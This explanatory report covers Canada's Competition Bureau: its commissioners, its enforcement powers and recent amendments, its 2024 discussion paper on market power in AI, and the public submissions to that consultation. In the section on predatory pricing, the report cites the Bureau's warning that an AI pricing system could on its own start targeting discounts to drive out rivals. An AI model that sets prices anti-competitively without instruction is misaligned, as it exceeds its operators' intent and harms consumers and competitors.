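# Canada's Competition Bureau: its leadership and its inquiry into AI markets

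## Who runs the Competition Bureau and what powers it has

The Competition Bureau is the law enforcement agency, with its head office in Gatineau, Quebec, that enforces Canada's *Competition Act* (1985). The Act covers mergers, cartels, the conduct of dominant firms and deceptive marketing. On 20 March 2024 the Bureau published a discussion paper, *Artificial intelligence and competition*, on how firms might acquire market power in AI. Market power is a firm's ability to influence prices, or to lower quality or choice, without losing its customers to rivals. The Bureau took public comments until July 2024 and summarised the 28 submissions in its What We Heard report in January 2025. Matthew Boswell led the Bureau throughout that work, and Jeanne Pratt has led it since he left in December 2025.

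### The commissioner

The Commissioner of Competition heads the Bureau and holds its main investigative powers under the Act. The Commissioner opens inquiries, asks judges for orders and brings cases. The Governor in Council appoints the Commissioner, which in practice means the federal cabinet does, since the Governor General acts on its advice. The law firm Blakes wrote in its *Canadian Competition Law Outlook* (2026) that the Commissioner "sets the tone for the entire agency", including its approach to mergers.

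Before joining the Bureau in 2011, Boswell prosecuted criminal cases as an Assistant Crown Attorney in Toronto and securities fraud cases at the Ontario Securities Commission. He became Senior Deputy Commissioner in 2012. At the end of May 2018, he took over as interim commissioner from John Pecman, an economist whose five-year term had ended (Government of Canada, *Matthew Boswell appointed Interim Commissioner of Competition*, 2018). In March 2019, the government announced Boswell's permanent appointment for five years (Government of Canada, 2019). It later reappointed him for two years from 27 February 2024, about three weeks before the AI paper came out (Government of Canada, 2023). He left about two months early, on 17 December 2025, citing only "personal reasons" in the Competition Bureau's *Statement from the Commissioner of Competition* (2025). He later became a partner at the law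 firm Norton Rose Fulbright, according to Law Times' *Ex-competition commissioner Matthew Boswell commences at Norton Rose Fulbright Canada*.

Pratt, a former lawyer with some fifteen years at the Bureau, had been running its mergers and monopolistic practices branch. She became acting commissioner on 18 December 2025, under a rule that lets a deputy exercise the Commissioner's powers while the office is vacant. In a Canadian Press interview the next month, published in Barchart's *Competition Bureau needs to keep foot on gas amid economic headwinds*, she said her top priority was "keeping our foot on the gas". The government then appointed her interim commissioner for one year or until it names a permanent one. Cartt.ca's *Jeanne Pratt appointed interim Commissioner of Competition* reported this before the 8 April 2026 deadline for permanent-post applications, which was listed in the Canada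 Gazette (2026), the government's official journal. Pratt still had the interim title on 29 October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Competition Bureau chief urges limits on non-compete agreements for employees* (2026), and no news of a permanent appointment had appeared by early December.

### What the Bureau enforces and who decides

Four directorates handle enforcement. The Mergers Directorate reviews proposed deals. The Monopolistic Practices Directorate investigates abuse of dominance, where a firm with a strong hold on a market uses it to shut out or discipline rivals. The Cartels Directorate pursues competitors who agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets. The Deceptive Marketing Practices Directorate pursues false or misleading claims to customers.

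The Bureau investigates in all four areas but does not rule on its own cases. Merger and abuse of dominance cases go to the Competition Tribunal, a specialised body that works much like a court. Cartel cases are criminal, so the Public Prosecution Service of Canada prosecutes them and the criminal courts decide them, according to the Bureau's description of its structure. Deceptive marketing cases can take either route, depending on whether they are civil or criminal.

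The case against Cineplex, Canada's largest cinema chain, shows how the Bureau and the Tribunal divide the work. The Bureau alleged that Cineplex had misled customers by revealing a $1.50 online booking fee too late in the purchase. In 2024 the Tribunal agreed and ordered Cineplex to pay nearly $39 million, a record for such a penalty. An appeal court upheld the decision in January 2026. The Bureau also fought the merger of the telecommunications companies Rogers and Shaw, but it went through with conditions.

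Cartel law applies to agreements between competitors, so it does not cover tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by reacting to one another without any agreement. Algorithmic pricing, the use of algorithms to set or recommend prices, could make such reactions faster and easier.

### What Parliament changed between 2022 and 2024

Parliament amended the Act in June 2022, December 2023 and June 2024. The amendments included three changes relevant to AI: larger penalties for abuse of dominance, a power to study whole markets, and a tougher test for mergers.

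Before 2022, the maximum penalty for abuse of dominance was $10 million for a first order and $15 million for a later one, which is small for the largest technology companies. Section 79 of the Act now lets the Tribunal order up to $25 million ($35 million for a later order) or three times the benefit the firm gained from the conduct, whichever is greater. If that benefit cannot reasonably be determined, 3% of the firm's annual worldwide revenue replaces the second amount. For a company with worldwide revenue of $100 billion, the maximum would then be $3 billion.

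In the second round of amendments, the Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Excise Tax Act and the Competition Act* (2023) gave the Bureau the power to study markets. It also repealed section 96, which had allowed a harmful merger to proceed if its efficiency gains were large enough to outweigh and offset the harm.

The third round shifted the burden of proof in some merger cases. The Act had previously barred the Tribunal from finding a merger harmful solely because of concentration or market share. Section 92 of the *Competition Act* now requires the Tribunal to presume harm from mergers that exceed certain thresholds, unless the merging firms prove otherwise on a balance of probabilities. The test uses a concentration index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The presumption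 applies if a merger raises the index by more than 100 and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged firm's share above 30%.

In a market with five suppliers holding 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the two smallest merge, 25² = 625 replaces their 225 and 100, and the index rises by 300 to 2,550. The presumption applies, even though the merged firm has only a quarter of the market and is still smaller than the leader.

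Commentators disagree about how much weight such numbers deserve. Matthew Chiasson, in *Parliament Got It Right*, defends the presumption and stresses that firms can rebut it. Zhang (2026), in *The Hard Choices Facing Canada’s Next Competition Commissioner*, a commentary for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accepts concentration as a reason to investigate but not as conclusive on its own. He argues that a large country with few people will only support a handful of airlines or grocery chains. The 2024 rule goes further than he would like, but it doesn't treat concentration as conclusive, since firms can still present that kind of evidence if they meet the burden of proof they now carry.

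For AI, the bigger difficulty may be deals that do not trigger the presumption. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' market shares. If a firm with 40% of a market buys a start-up with 1%, the index rises by only 80 points, too few to trigger the presumption, however promising the start-up is.

Or suppose that a company renting out compute (the processing power, memory and storage needed to train and run AI models) buys a developer of foundation models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. This is vertical integration, in which one firm operates at several stages of production. If the two companies did not compete before the deal, it changes no market shares, so the index does not move.

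In cases like these the Commissioner has to prove harm the older way, from the facts of the market. The *Competition Act* lists factors the Tribunal may consider, including barriers to entry (anything that makes it hard for a new firm to start competing), network effects (where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it), and the risk that a merger entrenches the leading firms. The Tribunal may also weigh the loss of a vigorous competitor, effects on consumer privacy, and the likelihood of tacit coordination between the remaining firms.

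Small deals also pose a practical problem because the Bureau may not hear of them in advance. It can review a merger of any size, but firms must generally notify it only when the target's Canadian assets, or the sales they generate, exceed $93 million and the parties together pass a second size test, according to NCR Now's *Competition Bureau proposes two-tier merger filing fees, seeks public feedback* (2026). An AI start-up with valuable researchers and few Canadian sales could easily fall below that threshold. The Act partly allows for this by giving the Commissioner three years after completion to challenge a merger if the Bureau was not notified, rather than the one year allowed for a notified merger.

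### Consultation, market study and formal inquiry

The Bureau can learn about an industry in three main ways, and they differ most in what it can force firms to hand over.

The Bureau cannot compel anyone to provide information in a public consultation. It publishes a paper and asks questions, and firms choose whether to reply and what to leave out. Nobody answers under oath. The Bureau's 2024 work on AI was a consultation, so it received arguments and opinions but could not demand documents such as the contracts between a cloud provider and an AI developer.

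The Bureau can compel evidence in a market study, which the Act calls an inquiry into "the state of competition in a market or industry", without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. The Commissioner may start a study in the public interest after consulting the industry minister, and the minister may also direct one. The Commissioner publishes draft terms of reference, gives the public at least 15 days to comment, and needs the minister's approval for the final version. The study may then run for up to 18 months, which the minister can extend by up to three months at a time, and it must end in a public report. The minister's role is somewhat at odds with the Bureau's description of itself as independent, since the minister can stop a study from starting by withholding approval.

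During a market study, the Commissioner can ask a judge to order a person to testify under oath, produce records or supply written information. The judge must be satisfied that the person probably has relevant information, but does not need to find any sign of wrongdoing. An order can cover records held by a company's foreign affiliates, and it can bind a person outside Canada who does business in the country or sells into it. This matters in AI because many of the leading suppliers are foreign. Before the 2023 amendment, the Commissioner could obtain these orders only in a formal inquiry.

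A formal inquiry concerns suspected breaches of the Act and takes place in private. The Commissioner must open one if the Commissioner has reason to believe that someone has committed an offence under the Act or that there are grounds for an order against a firm. The minister can also require one, as can any six adults resident in Canada who submit a sworn statement of their evidence. The Commissioner can seek the same court orders as in a market study. A judge can also issue a search warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a breach has occurred and that evidence of it is on certain premises. A market study alone cannot supply those grounds because it does not start from a suspicion, but its findings might lead to a formal inquiry.

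### The Digital Enforcement and Intelligence Branch

To use these powers well, the Bureau needs to understand the technology it investigates. In October 2021, Boswell announced a new branch for digital markets (Vanderford, 2021, *Canada's Competition Bureau will create new branch to police digital economy*). The money came from that year's federal budget, which gave the Bureau an extra $96 million over five years and $27.5 million a year after that. The Bureau had spent $52.4 million in 2019–20 and had 382 full-time employees, according to The Logic's *Competition Bureau building dedicated digital economy branch*. Spread evenly over five years, the $96 million amounted to an increase of more than a third over 2019–20 spending, though it also paid for work outside the branch.

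Canada described the branch's design in a note for the OECD's *Optimal Design, Organisation and Powers of Competition Authorities* (2023), a discussion among the competition agencies of mostly rich countries. It planned for 25 to 35 staff in six teams, covering data analysis, new technologies, intelligence gathering, consumer behaviour, remedies and internal problem-solving. The technology team's task is to identify emerging technologies and their effect on competition, which the discussion paper examined for AI. Canada described the branch as an "early warning system" for the rest of the Bureau, a change for an agency that had mostly waited for complaints. It also acknowledged that several of the Bureau's new teams still had to clarify their roles to colleagues.

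The branch uses AI as well as studying it. By 2023 the Bureau was running algorithms over public procurement data to look for signs of bid-rigging. According to Canada's note for the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), the data unit can also collect fake reviews in bulk and search website source code for algorithmic pricing schemes. The unit is exploring whether AI agents could check how online design steers what people buy across large numbers of sites.

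## How the 2024 discussion paper says market power could arise in AI

The Competition Bureau published *Artificial intelligence and competition* (2024) to start a discussion, and wrote that it did not mean to predict outcomes or make recommendations. It described ways firms could gain market power in AI and asked readers which of these they could see in Canada. In a news release the same day, the Competition Bureau (2024) invited comments from companies doing business in AI markets and experts in the technology.

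Most of the Bureau's claims are therefore conditional. The paper gives no Canadian market shares, and its discussion of chips and cloud computing names no suppliers. The Bureau also expects some benefits, since AI can encourage innovation and make it easier for new firms to enter a market. It asked whether any part of the AI sector deserved a market study.

### The three layers of the supply chain

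The Competition Bureau divides AI production into three layers. Infrastructure is the supply of compute and data. Development is the creation of AI models and the algorithms behind them. Deployment is the sale of finished products to customers.

A chatbot involves all three layers. Its infrastructure consists of a large body of text and the compute to process it. In the development layer, engineers use both to build a large language model, which learns patterns from the text and uses them to predict the next word. Deployment is the release of the chatbot. A self-driving car has the same layers, except that its developers train the software on images, video and sound.

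A company can work in one layer or in several. The firm that releases a chatbot might build its own model or pay for access to someone else's, often through an application programming interface (a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's). A firm that lacks an input has to get it from a supplier that may also be a competitor. Much of the Bureau's concern about market power comes from suppliers having this dual role.

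### The cost of compute

AI developers mostly use specialised chips. The most popular are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can perform many calculations at once. A few firms design the leading chips and a few manufacture them. Developers without their own data centres usually rent computing power from cloud companies, and the main suppliers are a few large technology firms.

The Competition Bureau sees the high upfront cost of compute as a barrier to new entrants. A start-up would probably have to rent compute from a large technology company that may also be competing with it to build models. A GPU shortage was making the problem worse when the Bureau wrote the paper.

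The Bureau describes the cloud and chip markets as both highly concentrated, relying on *Computational Power and AI* (2023) rather than its own measurements. Vipra and Myers West wrote that study for the AI Now Institute, a US research group that favours stronger competition enforcement. They found that Nvidia's nearest competitors in chip design were at least a year behind it. Nvidia also benefited from its CUDA software, which many AI developers already knew how to use. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took roughly 70–80% of the revenue from making the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the equipment needed to print them.

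Vipra and Myers West, citing a trade-press article, put shares of the cloud computing market in early 2023 at 32% for Amazon, 23% for Microsoft and 10% for Google. Those three shares contribute 1,653 points to the concentration index used in Canadian merger law. If every other supplier was smaller than Google, the total was between that figure and about 2,000, which is close to the law's threshold of 1,800. The shares cover all cloud computing. The market for training large AI models could be more concentrated, because fewer data centres can do that work.

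*The AI Technology Stack* (2025), from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, broadly supports the discussion paper's account. It named the same three cloud companies as dominant, described switching between providers as difficult and costly, and listed Nvidia, TSMC and ASML among the firms in which chip production was concentrated.

The Bureau identifies few factors that could offset the cost of compute. It mentions that several large technology firms are designing their own chips and that some developers use publicly available supercomputers. These chips could weaken the leading chip designers, but they would not necessarily help a start-up that still has to rent compute from a competitor.

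Vipra and Myers West describe two other forces. The first is Nvidia's interest in having more cloud companies to sell to. Nvidia gave smaller providers such as CoreWeave early access to its best chips, and invested $100 million in CoreWeave. The second is better algorithms. By 2020, developers could match the performance of a 2012 model with one forty-fourth of the original compute, which means the compute needed had halved about every 18 months. But the compute that developers put into the largest models had been doubling roughly every ten months since 2015, so keeping up with the newest models still became more expensive.

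### Access to data

The Competition Bureau is less sure that data is a barrier. Developers had trained most well-known language models on public text that they found in open datasets or gathered from websites with automated tools, and newcomers could do the same. This training used billions to trillions of tokens, the small pieces into which software divides text.

Proprietary data, which its owner controls and can charge for, already mattered in some stages of development, such as alignment, where developers adjust a model so that its answers are closer to what users want. The Bureau thought that proprietary data might become more important if public text ran out. It cited *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which projected that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026 and lower-quality data between 2030 and 2050.

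The group revised its forecast in June 2024, while the Bureau's consultation was still open. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or sooner if developers trained models especially intensively. Firms that depend on public text appeared to have more time than the group had previously forecast, but were still expected to reach the limit within a few years.

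If developers come to need proprietary data, large technology companies may have an advantage because they have already collected large amounts of it in their other businesses. Other developers would have to buy it. A market for training data was emerging, but the Competition Bureau could not tell how competitive that market would become or what access would cost.

The Bureau names two developments that could reduce the problem. Better training methods might achieve the same performance with less data. Developers could also use synthetic data, which software generates and which may be cheaper than buying or collecting real data. But a model trained on another model's output can pick up its errors and become more repetitive, and the damage can build up if developers repeat the process. Researchers call this model collapse. Synthetic data may therefore help a newcomer without fully replacing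 human text.

### Scale, scope and network effects

Even if every firm could buy compute and data on the same terms, the largest might still have lower costs per unit because of economies of scale, which arise when a firm spreads a fixed cost over more units. Vipra and Myers West thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had probably cost more than $100 million to train. A cost of $100 million comes to $100 per customer for a firm with one million customers and $10 for one with ten million. The Competition Bureau adds that large technology companies can reach a large scale more easily than a new firm because they already have expert staff and compute.

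Open-source models are the most promising check on market power, since a newcomer can adapt an existing model without paying to train one. The Bureau suggests that policies supporting them might make entry easier. But it defines open source by whether anyone can view, change and share a model's code. A newcomer also needs the model's weights, the numbers it learns from data, and most of the training cost goes into producing them. A developer who received only the code would still have to pay for training.

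Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could make one each. The Bureau expects them to be strong for foundation models, because a company can adapt the same model for many uses, such as customer service, translation and programming. Firms that can sell for many of these uses could dominate. The Bureau does not identify a specific factor that would counteract this.

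According to the discussion paper, a firm that uses AI to make its product distinctive may face less pressure on price and gain some market power. Specialist firms can do the same, and the Bureau notes that new innovations could erode any advantage. Differentiation also makes it harder for rivals to coordinate, because they are no longer selling the same thing.

Network effects could strengthen a leading firm in two ways. A foundation model may become more valuable as more applications use it, which the Bureau calls an indirect network effect. A data network effect may also arise, in which customers generate data, the developer uses it to improve the system, and the better system attracts more customers. The Bureau did not find that AI was more prone than other digital markets to direct network effects, which come simply from having more users.

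The data loop works only if a developer collects useful data, trains on it, and gets an improvement large enough for customers to notice. The Bureau advises governments to counter network effects by making it easier for customers to use several models or move between them.

### How an integrated firm could shut out its rivals

Because a firm can have market power without abusing it, the Competition Bureau also considers how a powerful firm might harm its competitors, especially if it is vertically integrated. The simplest way is to refuse to supply them. For example, a cloud company could decline to rent compute to a developer whose model competes with its own.

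A margin squeeze can have the same effect while the supplier appears to be cooperating. The supplier charges its rivals so much for an input, and so little for its own finished product, that the rivals cannot make money. For example, a hypothetical cloud firm sells compute to a rival model developer for $8, although supplying it costs only $4. Both firms have another $3 of costs, and both have to sell at the cloud firm's price of $10.

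| Per unit sold (invented figures) | Rival developer | Cloud firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute | $8 | $4 |
| Other costs | $3 | $3 |
| Total cost | $11 | $7 |
| Price of finished service | $10 | $10 |
| Profit or loss | −$1 | $3 |

The rival loses $1 on every sale even though it is as efficient as the cloud firm at everything it does itself. If the cloud firm's own AI business had to pay $8 for compute, it would lose $1 too. The rival could break even only if the price of compute fell to $7.

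The squeeze also costs the cloud firm money at first. It earns $4 when it sells compute to the rival but only $3 when it sells the finished service, so if it drives the rival out, it earns $1 less on each customer it takes over. It comes out ahead if it can later raise its price above $11, or if the rival would otherwise have found cheaper compute elsewhere. A price that high would normally attract new competitors, so the strategy works best where barriers to entry are high.

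A firm can use tying and bundling to extend its power from one market into another. It ties two products if customers must take one to get the other, and bundles them if it sells them as a package. For example, a company with a dominant office program might include its own AI assistant, leaving few customers for the makers of independent assistants. The Competition Bureau accepts that these practices are common and often reduce costs, but it is concerned about cases where a dominant firm uses them to protect its position or become dominant in another market.

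Self-preferencing means that a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. Amazon Bedrock offers cloud customers Amazon's models alongside those of other developers, such as Anthropic. Vipra and Myers West compare it to an app store, where similar arrangements have led to complaints. The comparison suggests that Amazon could favour its own models, but it isn't evidence that Amazon has done so. The Bureau adds that AI could make sponsored recommendations harder for consumers to recognise.

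AI might also make predatory pricing cheaper. A predatory firm takes temporary losses to eliminate a competitor, and usually has to cut its price for everyone. With AI, it could identify the customers most likely to leave and discount only for them. If that was one customer in ten, the campaign would cost about a tenth as much. The Bureau warns that an AI system that sets prices could adopt this strategy without instructions, so firms may need people to check its decisions.

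### Mergers and purchases of emerging rivals

Firms can also gain market power by buying other companies. A horizontal merger combines the market shares of two competitors. The Competition Bureau notes that exclusive data or network effects could give the merged firm more power than its market share alone would.

The Bureau would object to a vertical merger (one between firms at different layers) if it was likely to increase the merged firm's ability and incentive to cut off competitors from inputs or customers. In the margin squeeze example, a cloud firm with no AI service of its own would only lose a customer by driving the developer out. If the cloud firm bought another developer, it would have a reason to drive the first one out.

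Conglomerate mergers combine firms in related markets, such as a maker of business software and a developer of AI assistants, raising the concern that the merged firm might tie its products together. The Bureau says that any merger involving a supplier of chips or cloud services could deserve extra scrutiny because those markets are already concentrated. It also worries about large firms buying promising start-ups before they become serious competitors, and about coordination between the firms that remain after a merger, which AI could make easier by tracking rivals' actions and responding quickly.

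Some of the most important deals in AI have been investments and cloud agreements rather than full mergers. Vipra and Myers West say cloud companies gave leading AI developers large discounts on compute, often together with an investment. In 2023, Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and its exclusive cloud provider, while Amazon had taken a minority stake in Anthropic worth up to $4 billion. Cohere, a Toronto developer, had Google as its preferred cloud provider and Nvidia as an investor.

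Such deals help a developer pay for compute it could not otherwise afford, which may increase competition between models. They also make the developer depend on a company that may sell competing models. The Bureau mentions partnerships as one way to obtain inputs but does not discuss minority investments or exclusive cloud contracts in its merger analysis.

### Four tests for government policy

The Bureau also advises governments on how to avoid restricting competition by accident. It uses four tests from its Competition Policy Assessment Toolkit, *A step-by-step guide to competition assessment* (2020). If a policy fails a test, officials should ask whether the restriction is necessary, whether a narrower rule would work, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

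The first test is whether businesses can easily enter a market and expand. For AI, the Competition Bureau recommends rules that do not favour a particular technology, that are consistent across borders, and that governments review regularly. It also suggests that lighter rules for smaller firms may sometimes make sense. For example, if every AI developer had to pay $200,000 a year for an audit, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on the audit, while a company with $10 billion would spend only 0.002%.

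The second test is whether businesses can freely set the price, quality and quantity of what they sell. The Bureau's example of a restriction in AI is a rule that needlessly prevents firms from offering open-source models.

Under the third test, businesses should have a strong incentive to compete. AI standards could weaken that incentive if they required firms to share sensitive information, such as costs or pricing plans, or were so detailed that every firm ended up with the same product. Safety standards might do either, but the Bureau does not discuss how to weigh safety against competition in that case.

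The fourth test is whether customers can switch suppliers easily. The Bureau supports interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together, and data portability, which lets customers take their data with them. A business that has connected its software to one AI model could then move to a cheaper one without rebuilding everything or losing its records.

These tests were designed for government rules, whereas most of the barriers the Bureau describes in AI come from the market itself. The Bureau acknowledged in 2020 that high start-up costs and economies of scale can be beyond a policymaker's control. Its advice on AI goes somewhat further, suggesting that policies could improve access to compute, data, expertise and capital. It does not say whether governments should do this by funding public computing facilities, by regulating the terms on which cloud companies supply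 their rivals, or by some other means.

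## What respondents told the Bureau and where they disagreed

The Bureau opened the consultation on its discussion paper on 20 March 2024. The first deadline for comments was 4 May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Competition Bureau Seeks Comments on the Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Competition* (2024), but the Bureau extended it to 7 July. The 28 submissions came from individuals, consumer groups, think tanks, academics, lawyers, industry associations and large technology companies. The Competition Bureau (2025) published them all except where a respondent asked for confidentiality.

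### How much the submissions can show

The respondents volunteered, so their submissions show which arguments people make about AI markets but not how many Canadian businesses agree with them. Those with the most at stake had the most reason to write. CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, for example, attached a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics (CCIA, 2024).

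In *Tech giants say they're a boon to AI development* (The Logic, 2024), Hemmadi found no notable Canadian AI companies among the published submissions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all named Toronto's Cohere as a leading competitor in foundation models, but none of the published submissions came from Cohere. Much of the evidence about what AI start-ups need therefore came from companies that supply them, invest in them or compete with them.

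Boswell (2024) identified four themes from the submissions in *Canada's Competition Summit 2024*, his opening speech at the Bureau's September conference. First, AI might help small businesses compete, or those businesses might struggle to get the data, technology and talent to develop it. Second, Canada needed good legislation as well as competition, and people needed to be able to see how AI systems reach decisions. Third, AI markets differed from other digital markets. Fourth, respondents worried about algorithmic pricing, collusion through algorithms, and deepfakes (realistic fake voices, images or videos).

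One difference Boswell mentioned was that AI has higher marginal costs, meaning it costs more to serve each additional customer. Every chatbot answer uses compute, whereas an extra visitor to a web page costs almost nothing. This somewhat weakens the discussion paper's point about economies of scale, because even the largest firm has to pay for each answer.

Boswell promised a full report by the end of 2024, and the Bureau published *Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Competition: What We Heard* on 27 January 2025. Staff drafted it partly with AI and then edited it. They had first tried this with their report on the summit (Competition Bureau, 2024). Its summaries of the responses mostly refer to "some" or "several" respondents without giving numbers, but anyone can check them against the published submissions.

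In its own takeaways, the Bureau said it wanted to monitor investment by large established firms, which might use their market power to stifle competition. It also thought AI could make some anti-competitive conduct easier, and left open whether existing law could deal with it.

### Whether control of chips, cloud and data keeps newcomers out

Respondents disagreed about barriers to entry, according to the Competition Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a note for the OECD that restates the consultation's findings. Some thought that large firms' control of cloud computing, AI chips and proprietary data could keep newcomers out. Others said that newcomers could use synthetic data and open-source models. According to Baker McKenzie's *Competition Bureau Releases Report From Public Consultation About Effects of AI* (2025), some also argued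 that many of the most valuable AI start-ups had not relied on large firms' data.

Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) developed this last argument in detail in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a joint submission with the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank. They reasoned that if large stores of data were decisive, Google and Meta should have led the chatbot market. Instead, the leader was OpenAI, which few people had heard of. Its ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors in April 2023, more than ten times as many as Google's Bard.

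They attribute this to diminishing returns from data. More data improves a model a great deal up to some point, but only slightly after that, so having enough matters more than having the most. Further improvement then comes mainly from better training methods and more careful selection of data. Manne and colleagues also feared that early intervention would backfire, because OpenAI was building a large lead and its strongest challengers might turn out to be the same technology giants that regulators wanted to restrain.

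This is good evidence that a newcomer can overcome a disadvantage in data, but much weaker evidence about compute, because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud with Microsoft's money. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, conceded in its *Consultation on artificial intelligence and competition* (2024) that chips and cloud capacity seemed relatively concentrated. But it argued that concentration has only an "ambiguous relationship" with competition, and that new federal spending on AI would give smaller firms better access to compute.

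Two other submissions went further. In *Comments to the Competition Bureau Canada on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) saw no clear evidence of market failure, substantial barriers to entry or exclusionary practices. That is a reason for caution, but the Bureau had not yet used its powers to look for such evidence. NetChoice (2024), a US trade association for internet companies, argued that today's leaders can quickly fall behind, citing OpenAI and DeepMind as newcomers that had often overtaken IBM and Microsoft. But Google owned DeepMind and Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, which makes the examples less reassuring.

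The case for stronger action came partly from consumer advocates. Option consommateurs, a Quebec consumer association, was mainly worried about personal data in *L'intelligence artificielle et la concurrence* (2024). Large digital companies can use this data to build detailed profiles of their customers and to train AI. This could let them control which offers people see, making it harder for new companies to reach customers. Customers may also find it hard to switch companies. For example, someone who keeps all their documents in one company's cloud might have to move thousands of files.

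Option consommateurs proposed that companies collect only the personal data they need and delete it on request. It also wanted every company to transfer a customer's data to a competitor when the customer asks, as Quebec and European law require. The association considered a federal bill then before Parliament too limited because it would have created this right only in sectors with a special data-sharing framework.

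The association also wanted the law to presume that some practices, including self-preferencing, are anti-competitive when a dominant firm uses them. The European Union already bans the largest platforms from ranking their own products above competitors'. A presumption would make cases easier to win, but it could also apply to arrangements that help customers. The discussion paper acknowledged that related practices, such as bundling, can have such benefits.

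Manne and colleagues were largely writing about a different kind of data than Option consommateurs was. A start-up may be able to build a good chatbot from public text and still struggle to win customers whose documents and history are with a competitor. OpenAI's success is stronger evidence against the concern about training data than against the concern about customer data.

### Whether partnerships help start-ups or absorb them

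Respondents also disagreed about the investments and cloud agreements that connect AI start-ups to large technology companies. Microsoft argued that start-ups gain money, credibility and sometimes computing power, while the larger firm can build on innovation at a start-up's pace. Hemmadi reported that the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a think tank, said such deals may be "acquisitions by stealth" because the investor can gain a high degree of indirect control. The think tank wanted the Bureau to examine whether the deals were really mergers.

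The software company Salesforce raised concerns, as campaigners did. It warned that customers might have to use a particular cloud provider to get a particular model, and that start-ups' products might stop working well with those of other technology firms. Salesforce had an interest in the matter because it had invested in Cohere, which presented itself as the independent option.

Manne and colleagues answered with details of three deals. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, then valued at $18.4 billion, which would be a stake of about 22%, with no board seats. Microsoft had invested $16 million in the French developer Mistral, less than 1% of Mistral's value. Microsoft had also hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and paid $620 million for non-exclusive rights to sell the company's model. Manne and colleagues found no change of control in any of these deals and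 no reports of exclusivity.

That does not fully answer the objection. Under Canada's *Competition Act*, buying a "significant interest" in a business counts as a merger even if the buyer does not gain control. A start-up can also depend on a cloud supplier that owns none of its shares. The three deals did not include Microsoft's exclusive cloud arrangement with OpenAI, a relationship that authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were already investigating.

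The two sides also wanted different merger rules. Manne and colleagues saw no evidence that AI mergers needed special scrutiny, and opposed any presumption against them. Option consommateurs thought market shares leave out much of what matters in AI. It suggested that the Bureau also ask whether a merger would help algorithms coordinate prices, and whether the buyer mainly wants the target's database or its algorithm. Merging firms would describe their datasets and algorithms when necessary, as Brazil's competition authority had required in one investigation. These questions could help the Bureau assess the purchase of a small start-up, which may barely change market shares.

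### What had happened to barriers by late 2026

Later events support parts of both arguments. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI as the top two in November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). These are two of the start-ups that Manne and colleagues used as examples, and they reached the top despite the technology giants' larger stores of data.

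Newcomers could also download strong open-weight models, whose trained weights are available to download. In December 2026 Amazon released one called Ergo. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85% (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026). A start-up that builds on such a model avoids the cost of training one.

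A start-up that uses an open-weight model still needs compute to run it. In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up a terabyte, which requires at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most start-ups would have to rent that capacity, often from a company with its own AI products.

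Training a leading model had meanwhile become far more expensive. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

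By late 2026, barriers were fairly low for a company adapting an existing model and very high for one trying to train a model as good as the leaders'. Anthropic and OpenAI had large investors and entered when training was much cheaper, so their success is weak evidence that a new start-up could still do the same.

### Whether the law can reach collusion by algorithm

Algorithmic pricing was one of the most common subjects in the submissions. The American Bar Association argued that it might improve competition by letting companies adjust quickly to market changes. Other respondents feared that pricing systems could arrive at high prices together without any human agreement, or that competitors could coordinate by using the same supplier's algorithm.

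Several respondents doubted that the law was "fully equipped to handle the complexities of AI-driven collusion", according to a passage of the What We Heard report quoted by Baker McKenzie. Option consommateurs pointed to the need to prove an agreement, which may not exist when two pricing systems learn to follow each other. The association contrasted this requirement with US law, which bans unfair practices without requiring an agreement. Investigators may also be unable to find out why an algorithm chose a price. The association suggested guidelines on transparency and human supervision.

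The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, said current law was sufficient. Its examples were tying, bundling, exclusive dealing and anti-competitive mergers, which the law does cover, and none of which raises the problem of proving an agreement. The Chamber largely did not answer the critics' argument about tacit collusion in its submission.

The Bureau acknowledged calls for transparency rules but did not want them to be too broad, because broad rules could reduce some of the benefits of competition. For example, if companies had to publish exactly how their algorithms set prices, competitors might more easily predict and match one another's prices.

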